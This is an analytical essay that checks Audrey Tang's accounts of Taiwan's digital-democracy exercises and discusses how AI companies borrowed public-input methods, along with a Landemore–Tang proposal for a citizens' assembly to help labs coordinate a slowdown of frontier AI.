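Landemore, Sorota and Tang wrote that digital participation on "hundreds of polarizing issues", such as Uber, had involved half of Taiwan's 23.5 million people. That number fits the visitor count of Join, the government's petition site, but the Uber poll had only 1,737 participants, less than 0.01% of the population. "Hundreds" is also doubtful. Tang had used almost the same phrase with OpenAI's staff to describe what Polis can do in general.

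Taiwan's Uber dispute took longer to settle than Tang has said. In a July 2026 transcript on archive.tw (2026), Tang said that the public's ideas became law and resolved the issue "within a few short months". Officials did announce their pledges about six weeks after voting began, but Uber suspended its service in 2017, and the government was still changing the rules in 2019.

In *Audrey Tang Wants You to Sleep More, Steer the Machine*, Graham introduces Tang by repeating the claim that trust in government rose from single digits to 70%. The figures appear to be the approval ratings of two presidents, Ma Ying-jeou around the time of the Sunflower protests and Tsai Ing-wen early in the pandemic. Tsai's handling of Covid is a much more likely explanation for the high rating than vTaiwan, which took up one topic in 2020.

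### Details that disappear in retelling

The story of the March 2024 assembly has changed the most. In the version on archive.tw (2025), Tang said the organisers had a full set of proposals to show the legislature "by the end of the day", and that legislators turned them into two laws, one on digital signatures and one on fraud. This leaves out the cabinet, which approved its own anti-fraud bill 47 days after the assembly, and the existing laws that the new legislation built on. The signature law, for example, amended a 2001 act.

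In another version, Tang said that TAIDE had combined the ideas from all 44 discussion rooms into one package, that 85% of participants agreed with it, and that the other 15% "could live with it". The published results include no vote on a package. Participants rated each proposal separately, and 85% supported one of them, stronger self-regulation by platforms. Tang's version presents everyone who disagreed as having accepted the outcome. It also omits the most interesting result, the collapse in support for making platforms disclose their algorithms.

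Accounts of the law's effect also differ. One reports that impersonation advertisements fell by 94%, and another that there is "essentially no" deepfake advertising left. A 94% fall would still leave 6,000 of every 100,000 advertisements.

Tang has also said that the ministry now holds assemblies "for every category of AI risk". The ministry's 2026 framework lists 20 types of risk, but its website listed two assemblies in June of that year. Tang may have been counting ordinary meetings with interested groups, which differ from assemblies of randomly chosen citizens.

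It is harder to settle how much credit Taiwan deserves for Anthropic's experiment. Tang said that the experiment was "referencing what we had tried in Taiwan". But Anthropic said it chose Polis because CIP had experience with it and Anthropic had worked with the Polis team before. These accounts could both be true, because Taiwan did much to make Polis famous.

### The charge of borrowed legitimacy

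Critics say that AI companies gain legitimacy by consulting the public without giving up any power. In its 2023 announcement, OpenAI listed this danger, "participation washing", among the problems that grant teams should address. But a team could only keep its own process honest, and had no way to make OpenAI act on the results.

Landemore now makes a similar criticism from the inside. She wrote in Noema on 4 August 2026 that OpenAI's programme "never amounted to anything close" to what the company's reach could support. The rules required the ten teams to involve at least 5,000 people in total, and ChatGPT has since passed a billion monthly users. In *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance*, she also criticised Anthropic, whose experiment had shown that public input could make a model less biased. In January 2026 the company published a new constitution for Claude, written by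 a small internal team with advice from outside experts and the model itself.

The usual defence of partial copying is that it still spreads good practices. Anthropic, for example, made the next attempt easier by publishing its participants' statements and its own doubtful judgement calls. In 2025 it used an AI interviewer to ask nearly 81,000 Claude users in 159 countries about their use of AI and their hopes for it, far more people than any Taiwanese exercise reached. But those users decided nothing, so the number of people consulted has grown much faster than their power. The defence was a good one for the first experiments in 2023, but it is weaker three years later, especially since a company could easily adopt Tang's advice to answer the top ten statements.

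A deeper objection is that the companies copied Taiwan's tools without the organised public behind them. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI and Democratic Publics* criticises research on AI and democracy for concentrating on temporary groups of randomly chosen citizens rather than the lasting publics that shape what people do together. Taiwan's history fits this criticism. vTaiwan had the backing of g0v, a community that had broadcast the occupation of the legislature and could embarrass a minister who ignored it. Anthropic could use Polis but had no such movement behind it, and probably wouldn't have wanted one. A thousand Americans recruited by a survey company don't know each other and can't easily follow up.

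### Citizens' assemblies for frontier AI

In 2023, Landemore and her co-authors cited Taiwan as a precedent. Her August 2026 plan for a global consultation cites Ireland, France, Meta and Anthropic instead, and mentions Tang only as a past co-author.

Tang's own framing depends on the audience. In the AI Now Institute's *Reframing Impact* (February 2026), Tang said that people in Taiwan "do not talk about future extinction risk" but worry about fraud. Seven months later, Tang and Landemore published an essay on slowing the development of the most powerful AI, with catastrophic risk as part of the background. These positions are compatible, since the first is about Taiwan and the second is about the world, but the essay's argument doesn't start from Taiwanese experience.

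*Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (Landemore and Tang, 2026) starts from game theory, comparing AI labs to hunters who can catch a stag only if all of them keep to their posts. Any hunter can leave to catch a hare, a smaller but certain meal. The stag stands for a shared slowdown and the hare for the lead a lab gets by racing on alone.

Suppose the slowdown is worth four times as much to a lab as the lead, and worth nothing if anyone defects. Waiting is then the better choice only if the chance that everyone else waits is above one in four. If each of five other labs independently has a 70% chance of waiting, the chance that they all wait is 0.7⁵, or about 17%, so the lab should race. At 80% each, it is about 33%, and the lab should wait. A modest increase in trust can change the outcome without anyone forcing the labs to slow down.

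Landemore and Tang think this trust requires inspections and a witness that all sides believe. They propose a citizens' assembly that represents humanity's diversity and is independent of labs and governments, because evaluators whom the labs bring in can't reassure a rival government. The assembly resembles the neutral hosts that Tang recommended to OpenAI in 2023, but on a much larger scale.

Tang's interview in Lawfare, an American publication on law and national security, followed on 7 October, illustrated with a photograph of the Taipei skyline. In *Citizens’ Assemblies in AI Governance*, Frazier (2026) introduces it by saying that American demand for AI regulation has surged, but that polls give only a broad idea of which proposals people would accept. The March 2024 assembly is a good example of what polls miss, because discussion there changed some of the participants' answers.

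A harder problem for the Noema proposal is that the witness must be credible in Beijing as well as in Washington. Taiwan makes this worse because one of the two designers is an ambassador for its government, which Beijing doesn't recognise.
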